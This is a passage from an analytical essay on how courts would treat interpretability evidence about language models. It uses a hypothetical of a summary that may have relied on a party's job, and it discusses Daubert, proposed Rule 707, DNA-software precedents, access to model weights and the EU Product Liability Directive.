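Explanations should help people tell wrong rulings from correct ones, rather than simply raise or lower their trust. Lowering trust across the board would lead to pointless appeals, which waste everyone's time and money. If 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, a useful explanation would make those 100 more likely to appeal and the other 900 less likely to. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in some rulings, giving different groups written reasons, counterfactual statements or translated feature-level evidence,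 and counting how many people in each group find the error.

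## Whether a court would admit and could obtain such evidence

A litigant who can't get feature-level evidence through data protection or AI law can try to get it through a lawsuit. The judge must be willing to let an expert present it, and the litigant needs access to the model or at least to the results of tests on it. Which evidence is worth demanding from the company that holds the model depends on what a judge would admit.

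### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. As Uslaner (2026) summarises it, experts may give an opinion if it is more likely than not that their knowledge will help the court, that they rely on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that they have applied those methods reliably to the case. The side that calls the expert must persuade the judge that these requirements are met. The rule has stated this standard of proof only since 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh rather than as conditions for hearing the expert.

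The usual tests of reliability come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children born with limb defects had sued the maker of a morning-sickness drug that their mothers took during pregnancy. The Supreme Court told judges to check experts' methods themselves, and suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
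- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for applying it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony and let judges use whichever factors fit the case, so a method need not satisfy every factor. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance, the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923).

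Experts who rely on AI have had mixed results under these rules. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* cites *In re Celsius Network* as an example of courts excluding AI-generated evidence when experts fail to verify it or explain their method. It contrasts that case with *United States v. Sterlingov*, where the side offering the evidence had laid an adequate foundation.

Federal judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition has a chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) want judges to ask what a model was designed for, whether the people deciding the case understand its limits and biases, and whether its output is reliable and relevant to the issue. They do not endorse any particular application, and they expect methods of explaining AI outputs to change rapidly. They advise courts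 to examine each system on the facts of the case rather than rely on precedent alone. A ruling that admitted a feature analysis of one model would therefore only weakly support admitting an analysis of another.

### Offering an output and explaining an output

Suppose the company in the salesman's case asks a model to compare its customer list with his new employer's, and the model answers "copied". If the company offers that answer to prove copying, the court needs to know how often the model is right about copied lists. A good validation study could show this without anyone examining the model's features.

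When an expert testifies about why a model wrote "liable", the model's general accuracy doesn't settle whether the expert is right. A model that is right 99% of the time may still have relied on the word "stole" in the salesman's case, and an expert could use sound methods to analyse a very poor model.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns the first of these situations, and only when no expert testifies, since Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI. For example, a company might have a technician who doesn't know how the program works print out the answer "copied". The current draft, which Furman reproduces, would require the company to show that the output meets the same standards as expert testimony. The company would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the answer, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could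 be enough.

Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude a system's output if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the output can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by citing studies that show a low error rate. Most companies would probably choose the studies over an account of the model's features, because studies are easier to produce and understand.

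Rule 707 was not in force in December 2026 and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took comments until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but kept it for further study, and Furman says the new version would need another round of public comment. The proposals open for comment from August 2026 include changes to only two evidence rules, 104 and 902, according to the notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands.

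The Advisory Committee planned an October symposium on whether it needs proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version of the rule was more than three years away. New federal rules normally take effect on 1 December, so the earliest date would be 1 December 2029.

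An expert who explains a model may rely on another model's output, such as feature names that a language model wrote. Rule 702 applies to that output too, so the expert should be ready to show that the names are accurate.

### A summary that may have relied on a party's job

Imagine a doctor sues a barman for $40,000 she says she lent him. He says he repaid her in cash. The judge's clerk has a language model summarise the file, and the summary calls the doctor's account "consistent" and the barman's "hard to credit". The judge, sitting without a jury, rules for the doctor. The barman asks for a new trial and calls an expert with a feature readout, a list of the features that were active while the model wrote those words. One is labelled "bar and restaurant work".

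The barman's first difficulty is relevance. The judge may reply that she read the whole file and would have decided the same way without the summary, and courts rarely question judges about how they reached a decision. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a Canadian visa case, *Mehrara v. Canada*, in which the authorities said their software only displayed information for the officer who decided. The court accepted this and found that neither the officers' working notes nor a risk indicator was relevant. If the barman's judge is willing to hear the expert anyway, the testimony must still satisfy Rule 702.

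The readout would do badly on testing because it yields no prediction about the words "hard to credit". It shows only that a feature was active, which is unsurprising in a file about a barman. The barman's expert could turn it into a testable claim by suppressing the feature and measuring whether those words become less likely. Suppose their probability falls from 60% to 35%, while equally large changes in random directions lower it only to 58%. The doctor's expert could repeat that test and might get a different result. The barman's expert should also show that the method works on other models, including some whose answers are known to depend on a party's job and some whose answers are known not to.

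Peer review helps both sides. The doctor's lawyer can cite papers in which simple probes were more accurate than sparse autoencoders, or the two peer-reviewed papers with contradictory accounts of the same small network. The other side can cite the many published papers on sparse autoencoders, but none of this work tested summaries of court files.

The error rate is the expert's biggest problem. Nobody has measured how often an expert who blames a party's job for a model's words is wrong. To find out, researchers could give experts a mixture of models with and without such a habit, hide which is which, and count the false accusations. They would need many trials. If the true rate of false accusations is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

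(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no mistakes in n trials falls to 5% when the error rate p is about 3/n. Fifty trials without a mistake would rule out only rates above about 6%, and ruling out rates above 1% would take 300. Even a 1% rate would produce mostly false accusations if very few summaries depend on a party's job, as with a detector for a rare legal factor. Research on auditing tools also suggests that planted habits are easier to find than natural ones, so the measured rate might understate the rate in a real case.

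Standards for this kind of analysis exist only as proposals, so an expert has a lot of freedom in how to do it. Analysts who made different defensible choices on GPT-2 usually reached different findings. Searching for a helpful feature makes the problem worse, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of features would flag about 655 by chance in a dictionary of 65,536. The barman's expert would be much more convincing if he had fixed his choices before running the test on the disputed file.

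On general acceptance, the expert can say that most interpretability researchers accept interventions as evidence that an output depends on something inside a model. They do not agree that a labelled feature is the concept its label names. A careful judge might therefore let the expert testify that suppressing this direction made "hard to credit" less likely in this file, but not that the model "distrusts barmen". In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. Under the committee's note to the 2023 amendment, forensic experts should also avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

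The doctor's lawyer could also reasonably object that the features may add only cost and confusion if the expert can already show that replacing "barman" with "accountant" changes the summary. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the risk of confusion or wasted time. The features would be more useful if the file only implied the barman's job, through details such as late shifts and cash tips. Those details are also relevant to whether he could have repaid $40,000 in cash, so changing them could alter the summary for a legitimate reason.

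### What a model tends to do and what it did here

The claim that a model treats barmen as less credible is different from the claim that it treated a particular barman as less credible because of his job. Courts draw this distinction in cases about drugs and chemicals, where a claimant must show both that a substance can cause an illness and that it caused the claimant's illness.

Suppose the expert takes 500 other files and creates two versions of each, one with a barman and one with an accountant. The summary doubts the barman in 30% of files and the accountant in 20%. The model clearly has a tendency, but most of the barmen it doubted might have been doubted anyway. The smallest share of these doubts that the job must have caused is

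(30% − 20%) / 30% ≈ 33%

A higher rate among barmen than among accountants isn't enough to show that the job was more likely than not the cause in any one case. The barmen's rate would have to be more than double the accountants' rate. For the same reason, when *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in California in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

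The barman has an advantage over the children in *Daubert*, because nobody can repeat a pregnancy without the drug, but the expert can run the barman's own file again. If the model doubts him in 60 of 100 runs and doubts an otherwise identical accountant in 20, the job must account for at least (60 − 20) / 60, or 67%, of the doubts. Apart from the uncertainty that comes with 100 runs, this would meet the usual civil standard of proof. Here is what each claim requires:

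| Item | The model tends to do this | The model did this here |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The same version, or one that demonstrably behaves the same way | Exactly the version that wrote the summary |
| Prompt | Many realistic files | The full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the vendor |
| Retrieved documents | A typical selection | The ones the model received |
| Sampling settings | The product's usual settings, over many runs | The settings used, and the exact text the model wrote |
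| Activations | Only for claims about internal causes | Only for claims about internal causes |

The sampling settings matter because a model usually picks each token partly at random. The temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token, and the seed fixes the random choices. Without the seed, the expert may not be able to make the model write the same summary again. But he can feed the original prompt and summary back into the same model and recompute the activations at every token, apart from tiny numerical differences. He must also include any hidden reasoning the model wrote before the summary.

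So a court needs the text and continued access to the exact model. It doesn't need to store activations, which would be impractical anyway. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer produces about 655,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the activations for a 20,000-token file would take up around 26 gigabytes, while its text would fit into about 100 kilobytes. Keeping access to the model is harder than keeping the text, because suppliers regularly replace and retire their models. Baker and Hobart warn that the algorithm in use today may differ from tomorrow's. An expert who can test only the new version can say very little about the barman's summary.

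### The precedent of DNA-mixture software

The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police had found a pistol in a house where a man with a previous conviction lived, and the law forbade him to have one. The pistol carried DNA from three people, and only about 7% of it came from the person whom prosecutors believed to be him. A program called STRmix compared two explanations:

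likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA results if he contributed) / (probability of the results if he did not)

STRmix reported a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded this evidence, but the federal appeals court reversed. It found that scientists could test STRmix and had done so, that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles discussed it, that standards governed its use and that many forensic laboratories relied on it. On error rates, the court cited a study that used DNA from 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them, and most of its false inclusions had low likelihood ratios. The court treated the dispute over very small DNA contributions mainly as a matter for the jury to weigh.

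In the barman's case, the sparse autoencoder and the software for suppressing features are the equivalent of STRmix, while the court's summarising model is more like the pistol. The decision helps him because it shows that a court can admit the results of complicated software even if it doesn't follow every calculation and the method isn't perfect.

Error rates are harder to establish for interpretability tools than for DNA software. A laboratory can mix the DNA of people it has chosen and then check whether the software identifies them. There is no such known answer for whether an ordinary language model relied on a party's job. Researchers can train a model to do so, but that planted habit is not a sample of the habits models pick up by themselves. Replacing a word in the file does show whether the word changed the output, and an expert could check feature findings about such effects against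 thousands of replacements. No similar check exists for whether the model inferred a job that the file never mentioned.

Laboratories also use STRmix repeatedly for one narrow task. An interpretability expert, by contrast, might study a different model, layer and concept in every case, so an error rate measured for one combination may not apply to the next.

### Courts outside the United States

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules for cases in which a party openly offers AI-generated evidence. A court could require that party to identify the system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to supply proof that it is valid and reliable. The rules would not force anyone to disclose prompts, because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. But Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the drafting committee, says that a court may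 refuse the evidence if a party keeps them secret. He gives the example that asking a model about an employee's *lack* of productivity can produce a materially different answer from asking about their productivity. A clerk's request for "the weaknesses in the barman's account" could affect the answer in the same way.

English civil courts have no equivalent of the Daubert list. Judges can restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, and can direct both sides to share one expert, whose main duty is to the court. A shared expert would at least avoid a contest between two feature analyses with different settings. A judge has also told expert witnesses to be open about their own use of AI, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). Under that instruction, an interpretability expert who used a language model to name features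 would have to disclose it.

### Who holds the evidence

The vendor of the clerk's product may, like most vendors, send each file to another company's closed model and get back only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Under a court order, the vendor could then produce the prompt, the retrieved documents and the summary, but not the model's activations, because it never had them. The same is true of a law firm that uses this kind of product.

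The barman would have to demand access from the model's owner, which is not a party to his case. Under Rule 45 of the federal civil rules, a court must protect outsiders from undue burden, and can refuse a demand for trade secrets unless he shows a substantial need that he can't reasonably meet in another way. To show that need, he has to explain what the model probably did wrong, and the best proof of that is inside the model. Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for situations in which a private company controls the proof and can demand a justification that nobody can give without it. They identify seven things that developers and deployers usually have and their opponents lack:

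| Source of asymmetry | In the barman's case |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, and the ability to compute activations from them |
| Data | The text used in training, and any tests on court files |
| Documentation | Records of design decisions and known faults |
| Logs | The prompt, retrieved documents and output |
| Expertise | People who understand this particular model |
| Compute | Enough computing power to run the file thousands of times |
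| Infrastructure | Working software for recording and changing activations |

The last three get less attention in disputes over access. If a court gave the barman only the weights of a leading commercial model, he probably couldn't run it.

Experience with DNA software suggests that a litigant would struggle to get the access needed to audit a language model. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, one such DNA program, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused disclosure because published descriptions had already allowed the defence's expert to understand the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that TrueAllele's developer had co-written six of the seven validation studies offered in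 its support.

The defence in *Pickett* could point to another program, FST, whose source code contained a rule for ignoring some parts of the DNA. The published method did not mention this rule, which later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The example is a strong argument for internal access, because reading the description of FST would not have revealed the fault. But lawyers could use it only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of the code.

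These disputes were over source code, but a language model's source code reveals little about why it calls a witness "hard to credit". That information is in the weights, which are worth far more to their owner than the code, so a court might be even more reluctant to order disclosure. On the other hand, the court in *Chubbs* pointed to validation studies as a substitute, which a judge could not easily do for a language model.

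Evidence can also be lost during a legal dispute. In *Mehrara*, the authorities deleted the spreadsheets from their visa software every day. The barman's lawyer should therefore immediately ask for the logs to be preserved and ask the model's owner to keep the old version, even if there is no prospect yet of examining it.

### What could replace full access

A protective order would let the barman's expert examine the model without publishing anything about it. The expert might work on the owner's computers and share the results only with the lawyers and the judge. This would answer most of the objection about trade secrets, but cost would remain a problem. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data, and they spent more than 150 hours on the search. At $400 an hour, 150 hours would cost $60,000, more than the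 barman's whole debt. US courts limit disclosure to what is proportionate to the case, so the court could well refuse his request because of the cost alone.

The judge could appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, as the trial judge did in *Gissantaner*. The owner may trust that expert more than the barman's witness, and in a civil case the judge can divide the cost between the parties. But a neutral expert still needs access, and in a small field may have worked for the company or hope to work for it.

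The model's owner could also run the tests itself, following a procedure written by the barman's expert and reporting only the results, so the weights would never leave its control. To guard against selective reporting, the expert could include unmarked files whose correct result he already knows, and the owner would have to return the results for every file, including those that hurt its case. This would probably be the most realistic way to obtain feature-level evidence about a closed model, if the owner has suitable tools for it.

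An expert can get full access to an open model immediately, but the results prove nothing about the barman's summary unless the vendor's product uses the same model. If the open model also rates barmen as less credible, the barman has a reason to ask for tests on the vendor's model, which may help him escape the circle that Cen and colleagues describe. Courts could avoid much of the difficulty by buying products built on open models and keeping a copy of each version they use.

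Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can often replace each other, so a judge does not have to choose between full disclosure and none. They propose a test for judges based on relevance, necessity, proportionality and the sharing of costs. Their argument is convincing for the claim that the word "barman" changed the summary. The expert can test that claim without activations if given the logs, the same model version and permission to run it a few hundred times. The argument is less convincing for a claim about what the model inferred, because several internal explanations can fit the same outputs, and documentation would not show which one is true. Cen and colleagues list this problem among the arguments in disputes over access.

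The revised draft of Rule 707 would create some pressure to give access to AI systems. Under its note, judges would consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences. But the pressure would fall only on someone who wants to use an AI output as evidence. The doctor never offered the summary to the court, so she loses nothing if the system's maker refuses to cooperate.

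### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive contains a disclosure rule that looks more promising. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. That presumption could help a claimant more than the activations would, since the claimant would no longer need an expert to find the defect.

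The directive would not help the barman even if his case were in the EU. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover discrimination alone or purely financial loss, such as the loss from an unjustified order to pay a debt. A parent who became clinically depressed after losing custody of a child because of a faulty summary might have a claim, but would have to show that the summary, rather than the judge's own view of the evidence, led to the decision.

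The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, including some for financial loss.
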